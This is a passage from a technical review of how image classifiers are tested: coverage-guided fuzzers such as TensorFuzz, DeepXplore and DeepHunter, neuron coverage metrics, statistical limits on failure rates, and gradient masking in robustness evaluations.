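A model of the input features makes coverage more explicit. The survey by Guo and colleagues describes two measures that use a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each training picture into a short list of numbers and rebuild the picture from it. The numbers may correspond to properties such as the slant or thickness of a handwritten digit. The tester divides the range of each number into intervals and counts the combinations of intervals that the test pictures cover. For combinations of two numbers, eight numbers with five intervals each give 28 pairs and 25 combinations per pair, or 700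 combinations. One picture covers 28 of them, one for each pair.

Some combinations don't correspond to a realistic picture. One of the two measures, Input Distribution Coverage, therefore filters out pictures that don't resemble the training data and ignores features that carry mostly noise.

Diversity measures are better suited to choosing seed images than to guiding a search around one of them. All the images within a small perturbation budget of a seed show the same content, so a good description of that content should hardly change. If it changes a lot, the perturbation has probably also misled the network that produced the description. Diversity measures can help a tester include cats in many poses, but they can't identify which imperceptible changes to one cat image remain untested.

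### A search that records its own moves

Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, designed a black-box search that does keep a record of what it has tried around one picture. It starts with SIFT, an image-processing algorithm that finds distinctive spots in a picture without a neural network. The search is a game in which one player chooses a spot and the other chooses nearby pixels to lighten or darken. The game ends when the label is wrong or the total change exceeds the limit $d$, and smaller successful changes earn a higher reward. In the experiments, both players pursue the same goal, so they act as a single searcher.

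The search uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs. It builds a tree of possible moves and stores the total reward and number of visits at each point. In each round, it follows moves that have earned high rewards or have had few visits, adds new moves at the end of that path, and finishes the game with random moves. It then updates the stored numbers along the path.

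The visit counts work somewhat like a coverage guide, since they direct the search towards moves it has tried less often. But they measure coverage of move sequences instead of the network's behaviour. Two sequences can lead to the same picture, and thousands of different pictures may affect the network in the same way.

The search took about 0.3 seconds per picture on a network that had won a competition for recognising traffic lights. It changed the label by altering an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 numbers in each picture. Each move set a pixel to its highest or lowest value, so the changes were large but confined to a few places.

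Wicker and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a search that finds no error guarantees that none exists within the limit. The conditions are:

- The search must explore the whole tree. Wicker and colleagues estimate its size at about 10⁶⁰ states for small pictures such as CIFAR-10's and 10⁴⁷⁰ for ImageNet's.
- Each value must change in steps of a fixed size $\tau$, so that the tree contains every picture on a regular grid around the seed image.
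- There must be no errors hidden between the grid points. If any picture close to a grid picture is misclassified, the grid picture must be misclassified too.

To meet the condition about hidden errors, they propose choosing a step size of

$$\tau \le \frac{2\ell}{\hbar},$$

where $\hbar$ limits how fast the network's confidence can change as the picture changes, and $\ell$ is the smallest change in confidence that can accompany a change of label. But if pixel values can vary continuously, two pictures on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be as close together as one likes, and their confidences will then be almost equal. The smallest possible $\ell$ is therefore zero, and no positive step size satisfies the formula. Wicker and colleagues give rough values of 0.5 for MNIST and 0.05 for VGG-16, which can't be true minimums over all pictures.

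Another gap in the proof is its assumption that every permitted picture lies within $\tau/2$ of a grid picture, where distance is the sum of the differences across all values. A picture halfway between grid points in every value differs from the nearest grid picture by $\tau/2$ in each value. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the total distance can be 3,072 times $\tau/2$. The condition about hidden errors would have to hold over this larger distance, which makes it far harder to satisfy.

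A simpler way to rule out hidden errors is to set $\tau$ to one brightness step, so that the grid includes every picture an ordinary image file can store. The guarantee then amounts to checking every permitted picture. With a budget of 8/255, each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values has up to 17 possible levels, which gives up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures.

In practice, Wicker and colleagues suggest stopping when the best adversarial example has not improved for a set number of rounds, and some of their runs used limits of 10 or 20. Their experiments also moved pixels straight to their extreme values instead of stepping along the grid, so the guarantee doesn't apply to those runs.

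## Whether coverage guidance finds more errors

A coverage guide keeps images that make a network do something new, because new behaviour may include errors. The direct way to test whether this helps is to run the same search with and without the guide, using the same number of queries, and count the errors. Few published experiments do this. Many compare a guided fuzzer with an entirely different method, and others only check whether coverage and errors rise together.

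### Guided fuzzing against random sampling

The best results for coverage guidance come from TensorFuzz, which stores an image if its activations are far from those of every image stored earlier. Odena and Goodfellow trained an MNIST classifier with a deliberately flawed cross-entropy loss that could return "not a number". The network reached 98% accuracy on validation images, and no MNIST image triggered the fault. TensorFuzz triggered it in all ten runs, each started from random seed images. Random sampling did not trigger it in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

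The TensorFuzz paper also compared an ordinary 32-bit MNIST classifier with a copy that had its weights and activations cut to 16 bits. The two versions gave the same label to all 10,000 test pictures. TensorFuzz then changed each pixel by up to 0.4, and for 70% of the seed pictures it found a changed picture that the two versions labelled differently. Random sampling with the same number of mutations found no new disagreements. In a test on a small language model, TensorFuzz and random sampling ran for 24 hours each. The model produced six of ten banned words with TensorFuzz and one with random sampling.

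Neither image experiment looked for ordinary misclassifications. The network may still correctly classify a picture that breaks the training loss. If two versions of the network disagree on a picture that still has a clear label, at least one of them is wrong. But a disagreement requires a picture for which the 32-bit network gives two classes almost equal scores.

TensorFuzz beats random sampling, but coverage guidance may not be the only reason. TensorFuzz mutates pictures that it has already mutated, so its changes can add up. After 100 steps of independent noise, a picture is typically ten times as far from its seed as after one. If the random baseline added noise to a seed only once, its pictures may have stayed too close to the seed to reveal as many errors. A better control would store mutated pictures at random, whether or not their activations were new, and keep mutating them.

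The baseline also ignored the classifier's scores, though for this numerical fault the gap between logits probably measures how close an output is to "not a number". Odena and Goodfellow argue that a gradient search would struggle with the fault because there is no obvious measure of this kind. But a badly written cross-entropy loss usually fails when a class's probability becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, since the logarithm of zero is infinite. With 32-bit numbers, that happens when the class's logit is about 100 below the highest one. A random search could therefore try to widen this gap. If TensorFuzz was tracking the logits, its coverage guidance may have had much the same effect, because unusually large logits are far from the stored ones.

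Scores would help even more with the 16-bit comparison. Suppose both versions label one picture "7" and an altered copy "1". On the straight line between the two pictures, each version switches label somewhere, and unless they switch at exactly the same point, they disagree in between. A search can find a point where they disagree by repeatedly halving the line. Any adversarial example that fools both versions is therefore a good starting point for finding a disagreement, and MNIST networks without special training have plenty of adversarial examples at a perturbation budget of 0.4. A search that used the margin would probably have succeeded on most of the seeds too.

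### Adding coverage to a gradient search

DeepXplore, the tool that introduced neuron coverage, allows a more direct comparison because its coverage guidance can be switched off without changing the rest of the search. It starts with a picture that several networks trained for the same task all label alike, then follows gradients to change the picture until one network labels it differently from the others. Its objective also rewards activating units that have not been active before, with weight $\lambda_2$. Setting $\lambda_2$ to zero removes this reward.

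Pei and colleagues ran this comparison three times, each time with 2,000 MNIST seeds and an activation threshold of 0.25.

| Run | Disagreements without coverage reward | With reward | Average change to picture without reward | With reward | Neuron coverage without reward | With reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 237.9 | 283.3 | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 194.6 | 253.2 | 66.7% | 67.8% |
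| 3 | 734 | 658 | 170.8 | 182.7 | 68.9% | 70.2% |

The coverage reward reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14% and raised neuron coverage by little more than one percentage point. Pei and colleagues still consider the reward useful because they think it finds more diverse disagreements. They argue that a raw count is a poor measure because anyone can slightly alter one picture to produce many disagreements with the same cause.

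That is a reasonable objection to counting, but their measure of diversity doesn't solve the problem. It is the average ℓ1 distance (the sum of the changes to all the pixels) between each generated picture and its seed. A tool that made the same large change to every picture would score well on it. To show that the errors were more varied, they needed to compare the generated pictures with each other or count the different confusions between classes. A larger distance from the seed is also a disadvantage for a search that is supposed to keep its changes small.

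Their timing tests also suggest that the reward slows the search. When they raised $\lambda_2$ from 0.5 to 3, the average time to the first disagreement rose from 0.19 to 0.26 seconds on MNIST and from 1.55 to 1.85 seconds on ImageNet. It also rose on their three other datasets, by 11% to 178%.

According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022), Harel-Canada and colleagues did a similar experiment in 2020. They added a term favouring higher neuron coverage to PGD, the standard gradient attack, and found that it made the attack worse at producing adversarial examples.

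The likely reason is that raising coverage takes up part of each step that could otherwise lower the margin. If the direction that lowers the margin fastest is at right angles to the one that raises coverage fastest, a step that weights them equally moves only 71% as far towards an error as a step of the same length that ignores coverage. The coverage term could make up for this by leading the search out of dead ends, but neither experiment suggests that it did so often enough.

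Pei and colleagues report that DeepXplore's pictures reached 34.4% more neuron coverage than the same number of random test pictures, and 33.2% more than adversarial examples. These results show that DeepXplore is good at raising coverage, as it was built to do, but they aren't evidence that the extra coverage exposed more errors.

### How quickly neuron coverage runs out

Part of the problem may be that neuron coverage soon stops giving useful feedback. Twenty-five random MNIST pictures can activate nearly every unit of a classifier. But in Pei and colleagues' three MNIST networks, ten random pictures covered only 26% to 33% of the units, and the whole test set of 10,000 covered 58% to 84%.

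The difference comes mainly from the threshold. In the test with 25 pictures, a unit counted as covered if its output was above zero. Pei and colleagues first rescaled the outputs in each layer to run from 0 to 1 and required a value above 0.75, so a unit counted only if it was among the most strongly activated in its layer. Results from their own tool, DeepXplore, agree with the higher figure. With the threshold at zero and the fully connected layers left out, it reached 100% coverage from nine MNIST seeds in about seven seconds and from 35 ImageNet seeds in about 44 seconds.

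A tester can prevent this by raising the threshold, but then cannot know how much coverage is possible. If 10,000 test pictures leave a sixth of the units uncovered, those units may exceed the threshold only on rare pictures, or they may never exceed it.

The feedback is even weaker for a search around one picture. Pei and colleagues compared pairs of MNIST pictures in a network with 268 units, of which a typical picture activated about 84. On average, two pictures of different digits had 46 active units in common, and two pictures of the same digit had 74. They took this as evidence that neuron coverage reflects different rules inside the network. If two pictures of the same digit already share almost nine-tenths of their active units, slightly altered copies of one picture will probably share nearly all of them. Coverage would then do very little to distinguish one perturbation from another.

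### Coverage-driven tests against gradient attacks

Yan and colleagues (2020) compared DeepHunter, a complete coverage-guided fuzzer, with PGD and concluded that PGD found more errors. Yang and colleagues repeated the study with more networks and added FGSM, the single-step gradient attack. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and EuroSAT (satellite images). The gradient attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on SVHN, and 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT.

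The networks misclassified more of the gradient attacks' pictures than of DeepHunter's. If the methods were equally effective, a difference at least this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments (p < 0.001). Yang and colleagues give no average error rates, so the size of the difference is unclear.

The paper also tested whether DeepHunter's choice of image changes was limiting the number of errors it found. One version could only add noise or alter pixels, brightness and contrast, and another could only shift, scale, shear, rotate or blur the image. Their error rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.45). The paper calls the second group of changes non-differentiable and says that gradient methods cannot use them. This is wrong for blurring at least, because a blur is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels and is therefore differentiable.

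The result is unsurprising, because a gradient attack would probably beat any search based on random changes, with or without coverage guidance. To test whether coverage guidance helps, the study would have needed to compare DeepHunter with a version that made the same random changes but ignored coverage.

Yang and colleagues came closer to such a control in another experiment. They collected pictures that a network misclassified after DeepHunter changed them, and sorted them by whether they raised coverage. They then retrained networks on one group or the other. If the errors that raise coverage are more informative, retraining on them should produce better networks. The two sets of retrained networks did not differ significantly on any of eleven measures of quality, most of them based on attacks against the networks.

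This is evidence against the guide, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit. The p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487, and six of the eleven were below 0.14. The eleven measures overlap, so they aren't independent evidence, but a larger experiment might have found an effect. The experiment also tested how useful the errors were for retraining, not how many errors the guide helps to find.

### Do coverage and errors rise together?

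Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied 100 networks in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 on MNIST or CIFAR-10, using designs from four families, and attacked each one with three gradient methods. For each method, they retrained the network with the resulting adversarial examples added to its training data, which produced the other 75. The project took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

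They estimated robustness partly with the CLEVER score, which approximates a distance within which a picture has no adversarial example, so a higher score means a more robust network. They used Kendall's rank correlation to compare each network's score with the coverage that the standard test set achieved on it. The correlation depends on how often, across all pairs of networks, the one with higher coverage is also the more robust. It is 1 if this is always so, −1 if it never is, and 0 if it is so for half the pairs.

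Neuron coverage had correlations between −0.16 and −0.29 with CLEVER scores. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage was less robust in about 64% of pairs. Among the other coverage measures, only strong neuron activation coverage correlated positively with robustness, and this correlation was weak and appeared only on CIFAR-10.

These figures are less relevant to search than the paper's title suggests, because the test set was the same for every network of a given dataset. The comparison shows whether networks with easily activated units are robust, but not whether a test set with higher coverage contains more errors for a given network. The correlation could also reflect differences in the networks' design. Dong and colleagues found that networks from the GoogLeNet family often gave the opposite results to the others.

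Their other, more relevant analysis compared how much the adversarial examples had raised each retrained network's coverage when added to the test set with how much the retraining had changed its robustness. The two were unrelated for almost every coverage measure. The exception was top-k neuron coverage, the share of units that have ever been among the k most active in their layer. On CIFAR-10, larger gains in this measure went with smaller gains in CLEVER score. But since all the added pictures came from gradient attacks, the analysis doesn't test pictures that coverage guidance would have chosen.

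Aghababaeyan and colleagues varied the test set and kept the network fixed, which is closer to the question a tester faces. They drew 60 random sets of ordinary test pictures at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000. For each set, they measured coverage and counted faults (groups of similar errors).

Each measure has 20 correlations, from four combinations of network and dataset with five set sizes each. The table counts those that were positive and significant at the 5% level.

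| Coverage measure | Positive and significant correlations with faults |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 2 of 20 |
| k-multisection coverage | 2 of 20 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 4 of 20 |

Chance alone would produce about one such result in 40. Top-k neuron coverage therefore seems to have some connection with faults, and the paper's statement that coverage and faults are uncorrelated is slightly too strong. But three of the four significant results came from one network, and the largest correlation was only 0.36, so top-k coverage can't reliably predict which test set would find more faults.

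Geometric diversity, which compares the content of the pictures and never queries the network, did much better. All 20 of its correlations were positive, from 0.25 to 0.39. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also checked whether their method favours diversity measures, since a more varied set of pictures might fall into more groups whether or not the groups are faults. They grouped all the test pictures, including the correctly classified ones, and found no positive and significant correlation between the number of these groups a set covered and its number of faults.

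The study used ordinary photographs and drawings with no perturbations, so its results apply to choosing seed images. They don't show whether coverage helps a search around a seed image.

The correlations may be weak because errors are so widespread. Dong and colleagues cite a finding that adversarial examples are spread throughout the regions into which coverage measures divide a network's behaviour. If nearly every region contains errors, a search doesn't need to reach a new region to find one. It needs to find the right direction from the current picture, and the margin is a much better guide to that than coverage.

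### A measure without thresholds

Newer coverage measures try to describe the activity of whole layers instead of counting units above a threshold. One of them, NLC, appeared in 2023. It looks at how much each unit's output varies over the test pictures and how the outputs of each pair of units vary together, a quantity called the covariance:

$$\text{NLC} = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i,j} \big|\text{cov}(n_i, n_j)\big|$$

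The outer sum runs over the layers, $m_l$ is the number of units in layer $l$, and $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the outputs of two units in that layer. For a layer with a single unit, this is the variance of that unit's output.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that the variance NLC measures can fall when a tester adds more tests. If two pictures give a unit outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two pictures with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the first two pictures are still included. NLC's designers therefore ignored any picture that would lower the value, but this makes NLC depend on the order of the pictures. If the pictures with +5 and −5 come first, all four count and NLC is 62.5, but if they come last, they are ignored and NLC is 100. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the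 order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%.

NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. In their experiments, a single layer accounted for most of the total. They suggest replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which better captures how the units vary together. But for a layer with 1,000 units, the determinant is zero until there are more than 1,000 test pictures.

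These are serious faults in a measure of how complete a set of tests is, but they matter less in a guide. Any fuzzer's pool depends on the order in which it tries pictures. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could still be useful for generating tests, and they consider its designers' experiment on guiding mutations sound. That experiment compared NLC with other coverage measures, so it can show which of them is the best guide. Showing that the best guide is worth using also requires a comparison with the same search unguided.

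However, a search guided by NLC risks discarding pictures close to the decision boundary, because a picture raises the variance only if its activations are far from average. In the example, the search would discard the pictures with outputs of +5 and −5 even if one of them lay close to the boundary.

The review also questions a common way of testing coverage measures, checking that adversarial examples score higher than ordinary test pictures. Many measures pass this check. But NLC's designers also took 1,000 test pictures and added adversarial perturbations that did not change the classifier's label. The older measures scored this set at least as high as the full test set of 10,000 pictures. The designers concluded that those measures respond to the perturbation and not to errors.

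Kim and colleagues reply that such pictures are useful tests because the perturbations have pushed them closer to an error. A search should indeed keep pictures that are close to an error, but a searcher who can read the scores can identify them from the margin, without a coverage measure. The designers' result may also explain why, in earlier studies that Aghababaeyan and colleagues describe, coverage was related to the number of misclassified pictures only when the test set included adversarial examples.

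### Whether the generated pictures keep their labels

All these error counts depend on the correct label of each generated picture, which usually no person has checked. Odena and Goodfellow limited the change in their 16-bit comparison to 0.4 per pixel because they expected nearly all such pictures to have a clear label. The limit does not guarantee this, since Tramèr and colleagues changed what people saw in many MNIST digits while staying within it. TensorFuzz adds random noise, which is much less likely to turn one digit into another, so most of its pictures probably kept their labels, though some may have become hard to read.

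DeepXplore looks for errors without labels by comparing networks. If two networks disagree about a picture with one correct label, at least one of them must be wrong. Pei and colleagues decide which by majority vote. This can fail because adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so two networks may make the same error and outvote the correct one. The method also misses every picture to which all the networks give the same wrong label.

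A norm is a poor guide to whether DeepHunter's changes preserve the label. Brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.1 produces a change with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, more than three times the usual budget of 8/255, but a cat still looks like a cat. Shifting a picture by one pixel can turn black pixels white along every sharp edge, which gives the maximum ℓ∞ norm of 1. Fuzzers therefore limit such changes separately, for example by capping the angle of a rotation. The safe limit depends on the subject, since turning a picture upside down changes a 6 into a 9 but leaves a photograph of a truck with the same label.

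These two kinds of error also mean different things. A classifier could misread a slightly darker picture in ordinary use. In an example from Pei and colleagues, a self-driving system steered correctly on one picture of a road but towards the guardrail on a darker version. An adversarial example within a small norm shows what a deliberate search can achieve, but a camera might never produce such a picture. Yang and colleagues compare DeepHunter's error rate with PGD's, but the two methods search different sets of permitted pictures, so the rates can't show which is better at exploring the same set.

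### Retraining on the errors

Supporters of coverage guidance often argue that the errors it finds help improve the network. Pei and colleagues labelled 100 DeepXplore pictures by majority vote, added them to the 60,000 MNIST training pictures, and trained three small networks for another five rounds. Accuracy rose 1 to 3 percentage points more than with 100 random pictures or 100 adversarial examples.

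This is a surprisingly large effect for so few pictures. In the study by Yang and colleagues, networks of the same three designs were about 98.7% to 98.9% accurate on MNIST, so they could improve by at most 1.4 points. Either the networks that Pei and colleagues used started out less accurate, or the other additions lowered accuracy, or the test pictures were harder than usual. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the coverage reward, because it doesn't include DeepXplore pictures generated without that reward.

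Yang and colleagues, however, found that retraining on generated tests, whether from DeepHunter or from gradient attacks, significantly lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures (p = 0.002).

The benefit of retraining also depends on which errors the tester holds back for checking. Aghababaeyan and colleagues took the ten largest groups of similar errors made by each of two networks. For each group, they retrained a copy of the network on 85% of the errors and tested it on the remaining 15%. The retrained copies classified an average of 67% of these held-back pictures correctly for one network and 69% for the other. On the other groups of errors, they got only 28% and 30% right. Retraining therefore mainly fixed the kind of error it included.

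The same is true across search methods. Yang and colleagues found that retraining networks on gradient attacks made them less accurate, on the whole, on DeepHunter's pictures (p = 0.024). Retraining on DeepHunter's pictures did not fix the errors that gradient attacks had found either. This held even when DeepHunter was limited to changing noise, pixel values, brightness and contrast, so they concluded that the two methods find different defects even with the same kinds of change.

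But the permitted changes differed. A shift in brightness or contrast can change every pixel by much more than the gradient attacks' budget allows, so adversarial training did not prepare the networks for it. Ford and colleagues had already found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made a network much worse at classifying images with severely reduced contrast. The different defects may therefore come from the different sets of permitted images rather than from coverage guidance.

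Dong and colleagues suggest a more basic reason why testing helps networks less than it helps ordinary software. When a test exposes a bug in a program, a programmer can correct the faulty lines and leave the rest alone, but retraining a network can change every weight. The retrained network may behave quite differently and make errors in new places, so the tester has to measure coverage and search for errors again from the start.

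## What a search that finds nothing shows

After retraining a network, a tester has to search it again and may find no errors. That result can bear on both how much of the ε-ball around a picture the network misclassifies and whether it misclassifies any point in the ball at all. The share of errors matters most if the worry is random camera noise, but a single misclassified point is enough for someone trying to cause an error. Random sampling can put a tight limit on the share while giving almost no evidence about whether such a point exists.

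### The 3/n limit

Suppose that the network misclassifies a share $p$ of the ball, and that the tester draws $n$ perturbations independently and uniformly from it. Each draw misses the errors with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident, the tester rules out every $p$ that would make this result less than 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n < 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

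After $n$ draws without an error, the upper limit on $p$ is about $3/n$. This limit doesn't depend on the number of pixels, so it applies equally to ImageNet and MNIST.

If 10,000 random draws find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.03%. A budget of 8/255 allows up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of a CIFAR-10 picture, so the classifier could still get about 10³⁷⁷⁶ of them wrong.

The errors could also be very close to the image. Uniform noise with this budget has a standard deviation of 0.018 per value, and 0.03% of normal draws fall more than 3.43 standard deviations below the mean. A flat decision boundary could therefore be only 0.062 away in ℓ2 distance without contradicting the 10,000 clean draws. The corners of the ball are 1.74 away, 28 times as far. Ruling out a flat boundary at 0.124, twice the distance of 0.062, would take about 900 billion clean draws.

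The limit also applies only to the kind of noise the tester used. If the tester sampled only corners of the ball, the limit is on the share of corners that cause errors, and the share of the whole ball that does so may be quite different.

### Why the steps of a local search don't count as draws

The formula assumes that draws are independent and come from the same distribution. Even a random walk that ignores the classifier's outputs breaks independence, because each perturbation is close to the one before. If one causes no error, the next few probably won't either.

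The relaxation time $\delta$ of a random walk is roughly the number of steps before its position no longer depends much on where it was. For independent draws, it is 1. If a symmetric random walk starts from a random point in the ball and finds no error in $n$ steps, the upper limit on the share $p$ is about $3\delta/n$ instead of $3/n$. With a relaxation time of 50, 10,000 steps without an error limit the share to 1.5%, the same limit as 200 independent draws would give. A walk that starts from the seed image provides even weaker evidence at first, because errors are least likely near the seed.

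A guided search such as Square Attack also violates the assumption about the distribution. It keeps only the changes that lower the margin, so it visits a tiny and unrepresentative part of the ball, and we can't calculate a limit on $p$ from its failed queries. Its failure is stronger evidence that no error exists than the failure of the same number of random draws, because it moves towards errors. But we can't tell how much stronger without knowing how often the search succeeds when errors exist.

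The $3/n$ limit applies to whole runs if each run makes fresh random choices. If fifty runs on a picture all fail, we can say with 95% confidence that a single run has less than about a 6% chance of success on that picture. But the classifier may still make errors in places the search never reaches, however often it is restarted.

### Estimating very small failure rates

When errors are too rare for ordinary sampling, a tester can break one rare event into a series of common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, did this with multi-level splitting, a method that dates from a 1951 paper on the transmission of particles. They chose a series of margins $t_1 > t_2 > \dots > t_K = 0$ and used the identity

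$$P(L \le 0) = P(L \le t_1)\cdot P(L \le t_2 \mid L \le t_1)\cdots P(L \le 0 \mid L \le t_{K-1}),$$

where $L$ is the margin after a random perturbation. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations and record their margins.
2. Set the first level so that a tenth of the perturbations have margins at or below it.
3. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
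4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps. Reject any step that leaves the ball or raises the margin above the level.
5. Set a new level in the same way, and repeat until the level reaches zero. Then multiply the shares that survived at each level.

Splitting needs nine levels to estimate a failure rate of one in a billion. At about 10 million queries per level, the estimate takes roughly 90 million queries, while ordinary sampling would need several billion to find a few errors. For a rate of one in 10³⁰, splitting takes about 300 million queries, and ordinary sampling is infeasible. This many queries is practical for a tester who runs the model on their own machine, but not for one who pays for each query.

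Splitting resembles random search, since both keep perturbations with low margins and alter them slightly. Splitting also records the share that survives each level and uses these shares to estimate a probability. As in random search, each step depends on the one before. With too few steps, the copied perturbations stay close together and bias the estimate. Webb and colleagues needed more steps per level on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

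One test of splitting used a tiny network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had already shown that, of 500 statements about this network, 172 had counterexamples and 328 had none. Ordinary sampling with 10 billion draws found no counterexample for 8 of the 172. By the $3/n$ rule, the failure rate for those eight is probably below 3 in 10 billion, yet counterexamples exist. Splitting found a counterexample for each of the 172, and a typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for ordinary sampling.

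If no error exists, the levels would approach zero forever, so Webb and colleagues stop once the estimate falls below a chosen threshold and report a rate of zero. In one experiment the threshold was $e^{-250}$, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Even with a threshold this low, a reported rate of zero doesn't rule out an error. For a CIFAR-10 picture with a budget of 8/255, a flat boundary at an ℓ2 distance of 0.40, less than a quarter of the way to the corners, would produce a failure rate of about this size. Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the nearest error may matter more than how common errors are when the concern is a deliberate attacker.

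The failure rate is more useful for comparing networks that all have some errors. In the experiment with the 10⁻¹⁰⁹ threshold, researchers trained an MNIST network to resist changes of up to 0.1, then measured its failure rate with larger changes allowed. Training reduced the rate for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 the rate began to rise after about 20 rounds. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) also measures how common successful perturbations are, alongside accuracy under attack.

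### Uniform sampling against local mutation

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared independent draws with local steps on real classifiers in *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*. The paper is mainly about software fuzzers, but one experiment uses four CIFAR-10 networks, with 600 correctly classified pictures for each and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

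They first drew 2,000 uniform perturbations per picture and found average failure rates of 14.4% to 17.6%. These rates are high for random noise, partly because the budget is twice the usual one. Pictures can differ greatly in their failure rates even when the average is the same. For example, a network that always failed on a sixth of the pictures and never on the others would have an average rate of about 17%.

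Four strategies then estimated the same rate from runs of 5,000 steps. One drew a new perturbation uniformly at random at each step, and the others changed the current perturbation by a small, medium or large random amount. The table gives the distance between each estimate and the reference rate, with its standard error. A value of 0.1 means ten percentage points.

| Network | Reference rate | Uniform draws | Small steps | Medium steps | Large steps |
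|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 0.159 | 0.070 ± 0.101 | 0.142 ± 0.108 | 0.102 ± 0.104 | 0.178 ± 0.109 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.176 | 0.100 ± 0.108 | 0.175 ± 0.114 | 0.140 ± 0.111 | 0.232 ± 0.116 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.174 | 0.122 ± 0.113 | 0.186 ± 0.117 | 0.156 ± 0.116 | 0.238 ± 0.120 |
| VGG-16 | 0.144 | 0.064 ± 0.093 | 0.141 ± 0.101 | 0.100 ± 0.097 | 0.191 ± 0.105 |
| Relaxation time | – | 1 | 45 to 56 | 10 | 3 |

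Uniform draws came closest on every network. Xu and colleagues take this as support for their theorem that the strategy with the shortest relaxation time gives the most accurate estimate. But every gap between uniform draws and a local walk is smaller than the combined standard error of the two. Uniform draws also have the shortest relaxation time by construction, because each draw is independent of the last. Xu and colleagues included them as a reference point and don't claim that uniform sampling is generally the best way to optimise.

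The three local walks don't follow the theorem's pattern. Large steps had the shortest relaxation time of the three but gave the worst estimates on all four networks, possibly because they often overshoot the ball and end up at its edge, where perturbations are strongest. The uniform estimates also differ by 6 to 12 percentage points, although two such estimates from this many draws on the same pictures should agree to well within one point. Something besides the choice of strategy therefore probably affected the results in the table.

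The experiment tests how well each strategy estimates an error rate, not how quickly it finds a first error. None of the walks uses the margin or keeps helpful steps, so the results don't show that random search is a weak attack. The relaxation times are the most useful result for a tester, because they show that 5,000 small steps without an error bound the error rate only about as tightly as 100 independent draws without one.

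### Robust accuracy is an upper limit

Most researchers attack every test picture and report robust accuracy, the share that the network still classifies correctly, instead of estimating the share of errors in each ball. Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of pictures with no adversarial example within the budget. An attack that finds an adversarial example proves that one exists, but a failed attack may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure for those pictures, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

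Two similar attacks can miss different errors. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares two such attacks, both of which change only a few pixels. On one defended ResNet-50, they left robust accuracies of 16.9% and 20.5%. The stronger attack found errors on 45 pictures where the weaker one failed, but missed errors on 9 where the weaker one succeeded. Counting a picture as robust only when both attacks fail lowers robust accuracy to 16.0%.

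### Gradient masking

Measured robust accuracy can be far too high when the attack follows gradients that don't lead it to errors, a problem called gradient masking. Suppose a network rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a grey pixel doesn't alter the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to move in. A larger change can push the pixel across the threshold and cause an error. Random search can find that error because it tries larger changes without using the gradient.

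The adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues seems to have learned this kind of rounding. They trained it against ℓ∞ changes, and Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it with ℓ2 changes. The table gives its robust accuracy under each attack. The four attacks listed below PGD are black-box attacks with 10,000 queries.

| Attack | ℓ2 budget 2.0 | ℓ2 budget 2.5 | ℓ2 budget 3.0 |
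|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack, one run | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At a budget of 2.5, a tester who relied on PGD with 100 restarts would have reported 36.0% robust accuracy, when the true figure is at most 2.4%. Black-box access alone doesn't avoid this problem, since the three black-box attacks other than Square Attack also missed most of these errors at the smallest budget. SignHunter changes every pixel by the same amount, which is only 0.09 at a budget of 2.5 and probably too little to cross a rounding threshold. Bandits estimates the gradient from small differences, so gradient masking can make its estimates wrong too. Square Attack concentrates its ℓ2 budget in a few places, so its changes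 there are large.

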